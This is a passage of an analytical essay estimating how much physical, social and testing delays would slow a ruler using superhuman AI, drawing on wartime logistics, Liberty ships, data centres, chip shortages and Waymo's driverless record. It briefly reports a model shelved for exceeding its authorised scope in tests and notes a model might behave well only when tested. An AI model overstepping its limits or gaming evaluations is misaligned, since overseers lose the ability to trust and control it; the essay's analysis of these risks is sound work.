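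More software also hasn't meant more use. Demirer and colleagues counted new apps in four marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. The number of new apps has generally risen since mid-2025, by very different amounts, but their total use in the first three months after launch did not rise in any of the four. The researchers can't tell whether the extra apps were poor or whether people had yet to discover them. Better AI could improve poor apps, but if people don't want another app, the delay is social. A state can avoid the problem of finding customers by ordering its offices to install a program, but its officials can still open it every morning and go on working from paper.

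An AI company's records show a similar gap. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. But it has reported no sustained doubling of its pace of development. Writing code is only part of the job. If coding had taken 30% of the staff's time, removing it would make the work only about 1.4 times faster, by Amdahl's law. AI also writes code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand, which raises its share without replacing anyone's work. Developing a model requires experiments that occupy large numbers of chips, sometimes for weeks. More chips would let the company run more experiments at once, so some of the remaining delay is physical. Where one experiment has to wait for the result of another, the delay is partly time-bound.

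### What surveys add

Surveys cover far more organisations than these records do, but they rely on what managers say about their firms. In *The state of AI in 2026*, the consultancy McKinsey reported that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. The share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed flat at 37%. The firms may still be reorganising their work, as factory owners had to when they adopted electricity. Competition may also have forced them to pass the savings on to customers, or managers may be unable to trace a change in profit to one cause. McKinsey's figures don't show which of these explanations is right, so they are weak evidence about what kind of friction holds firms back.

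The US Census Bureau repeatedly asks firms whether they use AI. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that the share answering yes rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. At that rate, it would take almost ten more years to reach 80%, but it will probably happen sooner because new technologies often spread faster after a slow start. The share of users overstates how far integration has gone, since a firm where one manager drafts letters with a chatbot can answer yes, just like a firm that has rebuilt its accounts department around AI. The Census share is lower than McKinsey's partly because most American firms are small.

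In 2023, AI Impacts, a project that surveys AI researchers, asked one group of respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and another group when machines would be able to do every occupation. Their combined answers gave an even chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. The 69-year gap does not measure how long society would take to adopt the machines, because both groups estimated when machines would be able to do the work.

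The gap between the forecasts for tasks and for occupations mainly shows how much the forecasts depend on wording. Both questions told researchers to think about feasibility, not adoption, and machines that could do every task should also be able to do every occupation, since occupations consist of tasks. Some researchers may have pictured practical obstacles when they thought about whole jobs, but the gap can't be used to estimate how many years friction would delay a ruler.

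### Whether stronger AI would close the gaps

None of the AI in these records is superhuman, so Krueger could reply that the remaining delays are human work that better systems would take over. Demirer and his co-authors partly agree. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, an article for MIT's business school, that they expect AI to ease the bottlenecks as it improves. Demirer told Eastwood that people do some technical tasks only because AI is bad at them, but he was more cautious about processes that depend on technical or institutional knowledge.

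The reply is convincing for much of the work in software. A better translator would have left fewer regressions in Bun, and a better reviewer could find faults that tired colleagues approve without comment. The model that Sumner used was also unavailable to the developers in either large study, so their results may understate what AI can do. But the reply is less convincing for delays that depend on customers' attention, on chips or on what happens when millions of people use a program in ways its developers didn't foresee. Demirer and colleagues also warn that software is by far AI's most advanced application, and that their figures may not apply to other work.

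How quickly stronger AI would help also depends on whether developers' output rose after they adopted AI because the models improved or because the developers got better at using them. Demirer and colleagues studied people who took up Claude Code within three weeks of its release. Their output levelled off under two successive models and then rose sharply when Anthropic released a third, Opus 4.5, so the researchers credit better models more than practice. Another study, by He and colleagues, found that output rose with each developer's accumulated use, but it couldn't separate the effect of practice from that of new models. An invented release date in August 2025, included as a test, appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones. If better models caused most of the rise, superhuman AI could bring large gains almost at once. If practice did, every organisation would need months to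 learn to use the AI, unless it could work without people who had that experience.

Greater capability doesn't shorten every delay. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. According to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026), the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI already had the model and plenty of customers, but it held back the release because it doubted how the model would behave.

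Enough expert thought might shorten part of that delay by revealing why the model oversteps its limits and how to correct it. Other copies of the model could help with the research, but they may share the fault. People would still have to watch how the repaired model behaved and decide how much evidence was enough. A stronger model could make that decision harder, because it could do more damage when it overstepped and might be better at behaving well only during tests. This is a single decision by one company, and other companies may accept more risk.

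A ruler could order the release anyway, since nobody could make him wait. But he would depend on the model more than OpenAI's customers would. If it exceeded its instructions while it was managing the police files or paying the army, he might have no loyal staff left who could do the work without it.

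## Wartime and recent records of building and supply at speed

A government at war can pay almost any price, take over factories and order people to move, so it avoids many of the delays companies face while waiting for customers or internal approval. The delays that remain are a guide to what a ruler with full authority would still face, although better planners might have removed some of them. In one case, a computer program took over much of the calculation partway through the operation.

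### Moving an army to the Gulf

When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the United States responded by sending an army to Saudi Arabia in Operation Desert Shield. *Army Experiences with Deployment Planning in Operation Desert Shield* (Stucker and Kameny, 1993) reports that in six months the US Army chose nearly 300,000 troops and more than a million tons of equipment and supplies, brought them to ports, and unloaded more than 400 ships at the other end. The research institute RAND did the study at the Army's request.

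The planners began without a usable plan. Their recent operations had been small or well prepared, and their exercises assumed that everybody knew the mission and the forces it required. In August 1990 nobody knew how many troops the country would send, and officials' view of the enemy changed almost daily. The computers that held the lists of units and cargo were overloaded and hard to use, and staff struggled to correct entries or reuse data from older plans.

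As the deployment began, Ted Kral, a program manager at the research company BBN Technologies, thought of a remedy that became the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool, or DART. It helped staff plan the movement of people and equipment from Europe to Saudi Arabia. According to Hedberg (2002), DART ran transport models in minutes instead of hours or days. A transport model uses a list of units, ships, aircraft and ports to calculate when each load would arrive, so planners can change the list and try again. If they need 20 attempts to find a workable schedule, the work takes nearly three weeks at a day per attempt, but only an afternoon at ten minutes per attempt.

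In the best-known claim about DART, Victor Reis, then director of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, said that the program had paid back the agency's 30 years of investment in AI within a few months. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) reports a similar remark by a former director. This is the judgement of the agency that funded the research. It is also little evidence of faster delivery, because a better schedule can save a lot of money by filling every aircraft without getting the last tank to the desert much sooner.

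Shipping took longer than any calculation. A cargo ship travelling at 15 knots covers 360 nautical miles a day, so the voyage of about 8,700 nautical miles from the American east coast to Saudi Arabia through the Suez Canal takes 24 days. If loading and unloading take four days each, the ship arrives with its second load 80 days after it first sails. With twice as many ships, the same cargo could arrive around day 24, provided that the ports could handle it. The Navy had eight cargo ships that were roughly twice as fast, but one of them, the *Antares*, broke down in the Atlantic with part of a division's equipment aboard. The official history, *So Many, So Much, So Far, So Fast* (Matthews and Holt, 1995), discusses that breakdown, the decline of the American merchant fleet and a backlog of supplies waiting for aircraft.

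Commanders' decisions added to the load. Conrad recounts in *Moving the Force* that when planning for an attack began, General Norman Schwarzkopf doubled the ammunition he wanted on the ground, from 30 days' supply to 60. A planning program can show a general within minutes how much ordering more shells would delay his tanks, but he still has to decide whether to order them, and the extra shells still have to be shipped by sea.

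Planning mistakes caused some of the delay. In November 1990 the United States ordered VII Corps, a heavy force based in Germany, to join the troops already in the desert. Harry Hamilton, an Army major who studied the move at the Army's staff college, found that the corps had no contingency plan and at first discounted the importance of transport. When the move faltered, the Army's European headquarters took over the transport planning. The corps was still receiving heavy equipment in February. The voyage from Germany takes about 18 days at 15 knots, so most of those three months were spent reaching the ports, waiting for ships, unloading them, and reuniting soldiers with their vehicles. Better planning could have shortened the waits caused by poor coordination, but not those caused by a lack of ships.

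DART is the clearest historical test of whether calculation or physical capacity limits the speed of a deployment, because it greatly sped up calculation without adding any ships. The first wave of troops deployed from August to October, largely before DART could have helped, and the second mainly from November to January. Both took about three months. The comparison is rough, because the second wave involved different forces and the staff had more experience by then. But if calculation had set the pace, the second wave should have been much quicker.

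Stucker and Kameny nevertheless thought that the Army would do the whole job substantially faster if it had to repeat it, because people had been trained and the procedures corrected. They also report that political sensitivity kept early planning among a few people at the top, so lower headquarters had to wait or guess at the mission. A ruler plotting in secret would face a similar delay, but an AI planner could shorten it by preparing the detailed orders without bringing hundreds of staff officers into the secret. The officers would still have to carry out the orders once they arrived.

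Poor information about cargo was another friction that could be removed. During the first Gulf War, supplies piled up in warehouses and desert outposts. By the Iraq war of 2003, the armed forces were attaching $150 radio tags to shipments to record what was inside, when it had left and when it was due. An official quoted in Government Executive's *Logistics Lessons* (2003) called the tags a key factor in avoiding similar pile-ups, and logisticians said the tags had saved hundreds of millions of dollars in shipping. Thought alone could not have done this, because somebody had to buy and attach the tags, but they were cheap compared with the ships and warehouses they made more useful.

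DART's time savings were also slow to spread. Breaking Defense's *Air Mobility Command tries AI to speed up airlift planning* (2024) describes new software that takes five to ten minutes to do airlift calculations that can otherwise take hours or days. The figure comes from Paul Selva, a retired general whose company makes the software. Planning flights differs from planning a move by sea and rail, and the later program may handle more variables. Even so, 34 years after Kral's idea, one branch of the armed forces was still waiting hours for the kind of calculation that another branch had cut to minutes.

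### A bomber an hour

The same question about design applies to factories. In 1941 the car maker Ford set out to mass-produce the B-24, a four-engined bomber that Consolidated Aircraft was assembling slowly in San Diego. Charles Sorensen, Ford's head of production, visited Consolidated that January and, by his own account, took a single night to sketch a plant that would make one bomber an hour. Builders broke ground at Willow Run, Michigan, in April. The plant completed its first bomber in the autumn of 1942 and had made only 56 by the end of that year. It reached one an hour in the spring of 1944, three years after work on the site began.

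Much of the delay came from design. Consolidated's drawings relied heavily on skilled workers to fit the parts together. Ford needed parts that people with little training could assemble without adjustment, so its engineers had to redraw the aircraft. Enough expert thought would have removed most of this delay, but not the need to measure real aircraft where the drawings were wrong.

Tools took longer to replace. Ford pressed parts with hard steel dies, as it did for cars, and toolmakers had to cut and test them. Steel dies suit a design that stays the same, but the Army kept asking for changes as reports came back from combat, and each change could make dies useless. Ford and the Army eventually introduced the changes in batches, while separate centres modified finished aircraft. A better planner might have proposed this arrangement in 1941, but it couldn't have known what the crews would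 learn over Europe in 1943.

Labour was short throughout. The plant stood in the countryside, nearby towns had few houses, and petrol and tyre rationing made it hard to drive from Detroit. The armed forces were also drafting workers. In one month Ford lost more workers than it hired. It later moved some of the work to plants closer to where people lived, which required only a better idea and some spare factory space.

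Superhuman planners would probably have saved more time after the first bomber than before it. Before it, workers had to put up an enormous building and make thousands of tools. The next year and a half went largely on redesign, training and rearranging the work, and a planner who foresaw the problems could have avoided many of them. But this is a guess about a single plant, and a planner with no experience of building aircraft by this method would have made its own mistakes.

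### What made the Liberty ships quicker

The US government also ordered a standard cargo ship, the Liberty, to replace ships lost to submarines and supply its allies. Sixteen American yards delivered 2,580 of them over four years. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, Thompson (1997) collected records from the four largest yards, which also built other types of ship.

| Yard | Days for first ship | Days for last | Record | Hours of labour for first ship | Hours for last |
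|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calship, Los Angeles | 273 | 48 | 31 | 1,735,000 | 475,000 |
| Richmond No. 2, California | 159 | 27 | 7 | 1,164,000 | 352,000 |
| Bethlehem-Fairfield, Baltimore | 244 | 40 | 28 | 1,199,000 | 465,000 |
| Oregon | 253 | 25 | 20 | 1,058,000 | 530,000 |

Richmond's seven-day ship was built as a publicity stunt under exceptional conditions, and the next fastest ship built there took 25 days. Calship's builders began work on the yard in January 1941, laid the first keel in May, and delivered the first ship in February 1942, more than 13 months after they started. The yard set its record 16 months later, in June 1943.

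The table counts days from keel laying to delivery, which makes the improvement look larger than it was. Workers built big sections of each ship inland, where they could turn a steel plate to the easiest angle for welding, and cranes then lifted the sections onto the hull. A ship could therefore spend less time in its berth partly because workers had done more of the work before laying the keel. This was a real gain for a yard with a fixed number of berths, since the next keel usually went down within a day of a launch. The fall in labour hours, 73% at Calship between the first ship and the last, is a better measure of the work saved.

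Economists had long given much of the credit to practice. One much-cited analysis found that each doubling of the number of ships a yard had built went with an increase in output of 11% to 34%. It measured a yard's equipment by its number of berths, which hardly changed, but Thompson found that the equipment at each berth had changed a great deal. Calship's first two grants, for 14 berths and supporting buildings, came to only a third of what the government eventually authorised. In January 1942, when workers had laid 19 keels, another grant paid for more prefabrication space and welding equipment. Bigger cranes followed after the fiftieth keel. Because the equipment grew along with the number of finished ships, researchers who counted only the ships could mistake the effect of new equipment for that of experience.

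One could reply that experience showed the managers which cranes to buy. Howard Vickery, the admiral who oversaw the programme, told Congress that the extra spending often came from "everybody thinking of something new". Thompson answers that the major investments closely followed increases in the government's orders. Calship's first contract was for 31 ships, and one just after the attack on Pearl Harbor added 109. On his account, better planning inside the yard would have changed little, because the yard was reacting to a growing war.

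Some of the speed came from sacrificing quality. More than a tenth of the Liberty fleet developed fractures, a few of them disastrous. Thompson blames poor supervision and careless welding by workers whose pay rewarded speed, and he found that ships built with less labour were more likely to crack. Engineers later also blamed steel that turned brittle in cold water and square hatch corners that concentrated the strain. Better understanding could have prevented those two faults at the design stage, but a manager in a hurry could still have accepted bad welds.

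In a 1997 draft, Thompson concluded that equipment, lower quality, new methods and fuller use of the yard explained almost all of the growth in productivity on the Liberty ships, leaving almost nothing to learning. In the study he published in 2001, he claimed only that estimates of learning change a good deal once they include the new figures on equipment, and that part of the gain came at the expense of quality. The weaker claim is safer, but either version makes the Liberty ships a poor example of people becoming faster through cleverness alone. In the draft, Thompson also attributed perhaps half of the growth in productivity to the first dozen or so ships, which workers built while the yards were unfinished.

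That slow start was partly justified, because if Calship had waited until every crane was in place, it would have built its first ship much faster but delivered it later. A superhuman planner might have ordered the cranes in January 1941 instead of June 1942 if it had guessed how many ships the country would want, but the crane makers would still have needed the capacity to supply them.

Shipyards could not overcome a shortage of materials by working faster. By 1942 the government had more shipbuilding capacity than steel to supply it, and it cancelled a huge new yard that the boatbuilder Andrew Higgins was preparing. With steel short, even a genius running that yard would not have increased the total number of ships built. Higgins blamed rival shipbuilders and set off several congressional inquiries, but Naval Gazing (2021), a naval history blog, reports that the government's evidence of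 a steel shortage prevailed.

### Growth under wartime pressure

Denain and Rivière (2026) of Epoch AI compare several such efforts in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* to judge how fast a sudden demand for robots could raise production. They give the factor by which output grew per year before and after each shock.

| Product | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| US fighter aircraft, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 |
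| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1 | 4.65 |
| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | about 1 | 1.7 |

American fighter production doubled in about eight months at the wartime rate, when it would have taken about three years at the earlier rate. Money and authority clearly sped up production a great deal, and human managers achieved all of it. Shell production grew far more slowly after 2022, when governments bought more but did not turn their whole economies over to the war.

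The wartime gains were also narrow. The economic historian Alexander Field argues that total factor productivity in American manufacturing, the output from a given amount of labour and equipment, fell between 1941 and 1948. Factories had become very good at making ships and bombers, but that skill was of little use once people wanted other things. A ruler who needs many copies of a few standard products can therefore expect more from an emergency programme than one who has promised to make a whole country richer.

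### A data centre in 122 days

The best recent example of building at speed comes from the AI industry. In September 2024, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, announced that it had built Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia chips in Memphis, Tennessee, in 122 days. The company says outsiders had told it to expect 24 months. If that estimate was right, xAI took about a sixth of the normal time.

Much of that saving came from things that already existed. xAI installed the chips in a disused factory where Electrolux had made kitchen appliances, so it didn't need to build a new shell. The local grid could supply only a fraction of the power at first, so the company brought in trailer-mounted gas turbines. It used large batteries from Tesla, another of Musk's companies, to smooth out the demand. Musk had also sent thousands of Nvidia chips ordered by Tesla to his other firms, saying that Tesla had nowhere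 to plug them in.

xAI got round a social friction at Colossus by running its turbines without air-pollution permits, arguing that temporary equipment didn't need them. Residents and environmental lawyers objected. The county health department didn't grant a permit for 15 turbines until July 2025, nearly a year after the cluster started work.

The 122 days cover only the assembly of a computer from parts that others had spent years learning to make. They don't include the time Nvidia's suppliers took to produce the chips or the time other firms took to build the turbines. Quick and imaginative management shortened the assembly, and a superhuman manager might shorten it further. Doing the same in fifty cities at once would be harder, because the supply of empty factories near gas pipelines and turbines for hire is limited.

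### Current waits for plants, power and memory

New factories take longer than refitted ones, and the difference between countries is large. Denain and Rivière estimate that, with unlimited money and demand, a robot factory could open in six to nine months in China, where ten to twelve is more usual. In most Western countries an equivalent project takes two years or more. Tesla's Shanghai plant was making trial cars eight months after construction began. Car factories in China and the West use similar concrete and machines, so most of the gap can't be due to physical limits. It is probably due to permits, the distance between suppliers, and builders' experience. Better organisation, or a government that gave orders, would reduce some of these delays.

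Chip plants take longer even when builders hurry. The Taiwanese chip maker TSMC began building its first advanced factory in Arizona in 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024, after delays it blamed partly on a shortage of skilled workers. At Kumamoto in Japan, builders working around the clock put up a TSMC plant for less advanced chips in under two years, but volume production began only in December 2024, about ten months after the plant opened. Engineers need those months to install machines and adjust hundreds of production steps until enough of the chips work.

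Electrical equipment has become a bottleneck. In 2025 buyers of large power transformers, which change the voltage between power stations and the grid, commonly waited two to three years, and makers of the biggest gas turbines were taking orders for delivery near the end of the decade. Most of the wait is a queue for factory capacity, which manufacturers have been slow to expand because earlier booms collapsed and left them with idle plants. The delay is therefore partly social, since it depends on whether suppliers trust that demand will last. A government could remove some of it by guaranteeing orders for ten years. But three companies, in the United States, Germany and Japan, make most of the world's large gas turbines, and a government elsewhere has no authority over them.

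Companies with access to the best AI face shortages too. In November 2025 Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, which has the right to use OpenAI's models, said the company had chips in stock that it could not install because it lacked buildings with power. A month later the memory maker Micron said it could supply only half to two thirds of what several of its main customers wanted, and that it expected the shortage to last beyond 2026. AI chips need large amounts of fast memory, and new memory plants take years to build.

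The shortages can't refute Krueger, because nobody has yet put a million copies of a brilliant engineer to work redesigning an electrical transformer. They do count against the weaker claim that today's abundant cognitive work already makes physical inputs easy to get. So far, that work has raised demand for those inputs faster than supply.

### Designing around what is scarce

If a part is scarce, a good engineer looks for a design that doesn't need it. The builders of the Liberty ship gave it an old-fashioned steam engine because the Navy needed the country's limited supply of turbines and gears for warships. The ship was slow, but many workshops could make its engine. Choosing that engine took thought but no new factory, and it avoided a physical friction that would have held up hundreds of ships.

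Other substitutes need a new industry. After Japan seized the rubber plantations of South-East Asia, the United States turned to synthetic rubber. Chemists already knew how to make it, but Denain and Rivière note that the industry took four years to build from almost nothing, despite massive government funding and the urgency of war. Even if an AI had supplied the recipe on the first day, somebody would have had to build the chemical plants.

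Robots are a more promising current example. A human-shaped robot typically needs 20 to 40 reducers, gears that let a small motor lift a heavy limb, and Denain and Rivière think these are the parts most likely to run out first. Hands with dozens of small motors could triple that number. But many warehouse jobs don't require such hands, and better control software has already let robots with simple grippers do precise work. Thinking can therefore replace hardware, at least for jobs a gripper can do. Denain and Rivière assume human engineers and managers throughout, so a superhuman designer might beat their estimates.

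The same approach can reduce the amount of freight. Conrad suggested that the Army might do better in the long run to use less fuel and ammunition than to concentrate on carrying more of them forward. Replacing tanks with lighter ones would take years. An AI company short of memory has a quicker option, because its engineers can rewrite the software so that a model uses less memory, which requires no new plant. How long a redesign takes therefore depends mostly on whether existing machines can make the new version.

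Converting an existing factory can save time where new construction is slow. Denain and Rivière report that Ford converted its Louisville assembly plant to electric vehicles in eight to ten months, while a new Western factory takes two years or more. In China, where builders can finish a new plant in six to nine months, conversion seems to save little. The Louisville plant also made cars both before and after its conversion. A furniture factory would presumably take longer to convert to making motors, because fewer of its machines and workers would suit the new product.

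A usurper can reuse existing equipment more easily than a growing economy can, because he needs less and controls the state's warehouses, vehicles, data centres and spare parts. An AI that searched every inventory in the country might find what he needed within days, as with the ports that turned out to have usable scanners. But stocks built up for other purposes rarely match exactly, and officials who dislike him may have recorded them badly. The stocks also run down, and when an imported part wears out, he has to wait for a replacement like everyone else, possibly behind governments that have imposed sanctions on him.

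## Testing and learning that take time

Testing and deployment take time for several reasons. Concrete has to harden, a bearing has to wear out before anyone knows how long it lasts, and an engineer can't plan the second test until she has seen the result of the first. Greater intelligence shortens some of these waits much more than others.

### Steps with a minimum length

A silicon wafer, the disc on which a factory makes chips, goes through hundreds of steps that add and etch one layer at a time. In 2021 the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade body, said this usually took about 12 weeks, and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced chips. Wafers spend much of that time queuing for machines, so better scheduling could shorten it, but the layers still have to be added in order. If the finished chip has a fault, engineers correct the design and start again from bare silicon. If the first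 fault kept them from finding a second, they need a third batch, and at 12 weeks a batch the two faults add 24 weeks. A better designer might have avoided both faults but would still have waited 12 weeks for the first chip.

Engineers usually specify concrete by its strength after 28 days, and an ordinary mix reaches about two thirds of that strength in a week. Careful thought can shorten the wait more here, because the wait depends on the recipe. Chemists have developed mixes that harden faster, and plants that cast concrete parts indoors heat them so they are ready the next day. A planner who knows this can order ready-made walls if a plant is close enough.

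Endurance tests are harder to speed up. Under the usual standard of JEDEC, an industry body, chip makers run samples for 1,000 hours, about six weeks, at 125°C. Chips age faster when hot, so at a commonly assumed rate the six weeks are equivalent to about nine years of use at 55°C. Testers run 231 chips at once, which helps them find rarer faults, but adding more chips doesn't shorten the test.

Regulators can sometimes keep a long test from delaying deployment without shortening the test. American rules let an airliner enter service before its maker has finished the fatigue test, in which machines bend an airframe through thousands of simulated flights. Until the test ends, no aircraft may make more than half as many flights as the test airframe has completed.

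### Learning curves

People who build the same thing many times get faster at it. In *Factors Affecting the Cost of Airplanes* (1936), Theodore Wright reported that the labour needed to build an aircraft fell by about 20% each time the total number built doubled. Researchers have since found similar learning curves in many industries, with different percentages. If the first machine takes 1,000 hours of labour and the rate is 20%, the second takes 800, the fourth 640 and the 64th, after six doublings, 262. The nth machine takes about 1,000 × n^(−0.32) hours.

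The formula depends on how many machines have been built, not on how long that took, so a ruler might hope to gain experience sooner by building faster. Suppose he wants 64 machines and can put a separate team on each. If he builds them in rounds of 1, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and then 32, every team uses the lessons of all the earlier rounds.

| Way of building 64 machines | Hours until the last is finished | Total hours of labour |
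|---|---|---|
| One after another | 23,900 | 23,900 |
| In seven rounds | 4,300 | 26,300 |
| All at once | 1,000 | 64,000 |

Building in rounds saves nearly as much labour as building one machine at a time, in less than a fifth of the time. AI copies that share every lesson immediately would make such rounds easier to run. A ruler in a hurry would still do better to build all 64 at once if he could find the teams, but that would take more labour, and all 64 machines could have the same beginner's mistakes. Learning from experience therefore takes some calendar time as well as volume, because each round lasts until somebody has built a machine and found its faults. If a gearbox typically fails after six months of use, a fast factory may have shipped thousands before its engineers hear of the first failure.

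Historical data can't easily separate the effect of cumulative output from that of time. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues compared 62 technologies and found that cumulative output predicted costs only slightly better than the date did. Output had tended to grow exponentially, so the two predictors were closely correlated. Gains from new equipment can also be mistaken for gains from experience in such data, as they were with the Liberty ships.

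### The driverless-car record

Driverless cars are the longest-running example of well-funded engineers trying to learn quickly from trials. In 2005 five vehicles completed DARPA's 132-mile desert race. In 2009 Google started the project that became Waymo, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Waymo (2017) reported that its first million miles on public roads took about six years and its fourth took six months. It was then sending out its first cars with nobody in the driver's seat. The company opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, 15 years after the race. By then its cars had driven 20 million miles on public roads, only 74,000 of them driverless, VentureBeat reported.

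By April 2020, Waymo had simulated 15 billion miles of driving and was simulating about 20 million more each day, as many as its cars had ever driven on public roads (Waymo, 2020). Yet it provided only 1,000 to 2,000 rides a week in early 2020 and didn't reach 50,000 until May 2024. The pandemic, permits and the cost of the cars explain some of that delay, so it isn't a clean measure of how well simulation can replace real driving.

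Simulation helped most with situations that engineers already knew about. When engineers replay a recording of a car cutting across three lanes, the other traffic can't react if the simulated Waymo brakes. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) explains that the other cars do respond in its newer simulations, so engineers can test rare events before a real car meets them. But the simulator also relies on real-world data. The version that Waymo (2021) described drew on more than 20 million miles of the company's own driving and on government crash data.

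Some failures still appeared first on roads. In autumn 2025 Waymo's cars stopped for school buses with flashing red lights but sometimes then drove past them. Engineers had designed the software not to hold up buses, so it could classify a waiting car as an obstruction and move it off, according to the recall filing quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* (2025). Waymo updated the whole fleet by 17 November, but on 1 December the Austin school district recorded its 20th violation by a Waymo car, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the road-safety regulator opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the repair had worked, because most of the violations came after it.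 Waymo says it has had no citations since March 2026.

A careful reviewer could have noticed at a desk that the two instructions clashed, so better thinking could have shortened that part of the delay. But it took more real school runs to find out that the repair hadn't fully worked.

In April 2026 an empty Waymo drove into floodwater in San Antonio, and a creek carried it away. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) reports that the company updated every car that same day. But the update was a stopgap that mostly restricted driving in bad weather, and in mid-May engineers were still working on the full remedy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026). Waymo also suspended its freeway rides that month because of trouble around construction sites. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*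 describes another failure, in which Waymos crowded into a car park where they waited between rides and honked at one another in the middle of the night.

Expansion was much faster once the cars worked. Liberal.gr's *Waymo* (2026) reports that paid rides rose from 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 500,000 in March 2026, and that seven of the ten cities Waymo then served had joined within a year. The first city had taken 11 years, so much of what the engineers learned there must have carried over.

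Learning to drive is probably no longer the main thing holding Waymo back. By September 2026 it had more than 4,000 cars in 15 cities, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026), but the number of rides had grown little since March. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) still put it at just over 500,000 a week, about half of what the company hoped to reach by the end of the year. Some of the largest American cities remain reluctant to admit the cars because they fear blocked traffic and lost jobs. Demand may matter as well. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) found that the cars drive nearly half their miles in California without a passenger.

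### Whether practice needs the real world

Tom Reed argues similarly about AI in general in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026). He claims that AI systems improving one another inside a data centre would not become superhuman at most practical work. His title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once people target it. Reed thinks AI gets good at what it can practise. It learned programming quickly because the internet has an enormous amount of code, and code is the work itself. For most other jobs, the internet has only descriptions and advice. He suggests that training on those is like teaching a chess program from commentary without showing it any games.

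Reed argues that even an AI that learns more from each example will often have no examples to learn from. He doubts that any AI company has data showing which of several drone designs would help Ukraine most. He thinks simulation doesn't solve this, because an AI that has never done a job can't tell whether it is improving at it. He mentions that human maintainers would have rejected almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accepted on a well-known coding test. Some data also won't exist until a product is on sale, because customers reveal what they want only by choosing. He concludes that AI will have to learn from real deployments, in "serial time".

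Krueger starts with an AI that already matches the best experts, but Reed doubts that such an AI could exist before companies had widely deployed weaker versions. That would support the LessWrong commenter who expected much of the integration to be finished before stronger AI arrived.

Reed admits he is partly guessing about the data, and his claim that they don't exist seems too strong. Hospitals, armies and insurers keep records of what they did and how it turned out, and an AI company could buy some of them, or a government could seize them. He allows for this when he says the owners of such data have more power than they realise. He also considers an AI that learns on the job as a capable person does, and replies that nobody could develop a good method for learning in new settings without varied real problems to test it on. But AI companies already get plenty of varied problems from their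 users. Reed would count that as deployment, so the dispute is partly about how much deployment is enough.

Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster of advanced AI, made the opposite case in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), a debate with Narayanan in the magazine Asterisk. She suggested that ten million attempts at video games might let an AI learn a profession from 10,000 real examples instead of ten million. If each example took an hour and the AI had to take them one at a time, practice would last 14 months instead of more than a thousand years. Narayanan agreed that such a result would be strong evidence against his idea of a speed limit. He said the most convincing evidence would be a practical skill, such as driving, developed mostly in a laboratory.

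Waymo's history partly supports both views. Its engineers needed years on real roads, as Narayanan would expect, but the company then entered seven cities in a year.

### Which replies shorten the chain

When each trial depends on the last, Krueger's point about choosing trials well is the most valuable of the replies, because each round avoided saves all the time it would have taken. But surprises can make extra rounds necessary.

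More copies mainly allow more trials at the same time, which saves a lot of time when the trials are independent. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of RAND calculated that driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they kill people no more often than human drivers do. A hundred cars driving day and night would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance, while four thousand would need less than four months. The calculation assumes that the software stays the same. If engineers change it after each failure, the old miles become weaker evidence about the new version. Waymo's 271 million driverless miles are still too few for the company to report fatal crashes separately.

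Extra copies can shorten a chain of dependent trials if people can list the possible results in advance. Suppose every trial has two possible results and each calls for a different next trial. A team with enough equipment could replace three trials in sequence with seven at once: the first trial, both possible second trials and all four possible third trials. A chain of 20 would take more than a million trials. The method also fails when something happens that nobody had listed, such as cars honking at one another all night.

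Simulation shortens each round of testing from weeks on the road to perhaps hours of computing, and superhuman programmers could build better simulators than Waymo has. How much time this saves depends on how well people already understand what they are simulating. Physicists can simulate a bending beam very accurately, but nobody has a comparable model of how a hostile crowd will treat a robot policeman. Engineers would have to study real crowds before they could simulate one, and the AI would have to learn again as people changed their tactics.

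### Skipping the tests

A ruler who accepts more failures can skip some of these rounds. Waymo's record suggests that this might save a lot of time. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports on a study of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. A government that wanted cars only as safe as the average driver could probably have used them sooner, although nobody knows how much sooner. Deploying early also produces data faster, so an untested system may improve more quickly than one that stays in the laboratory.

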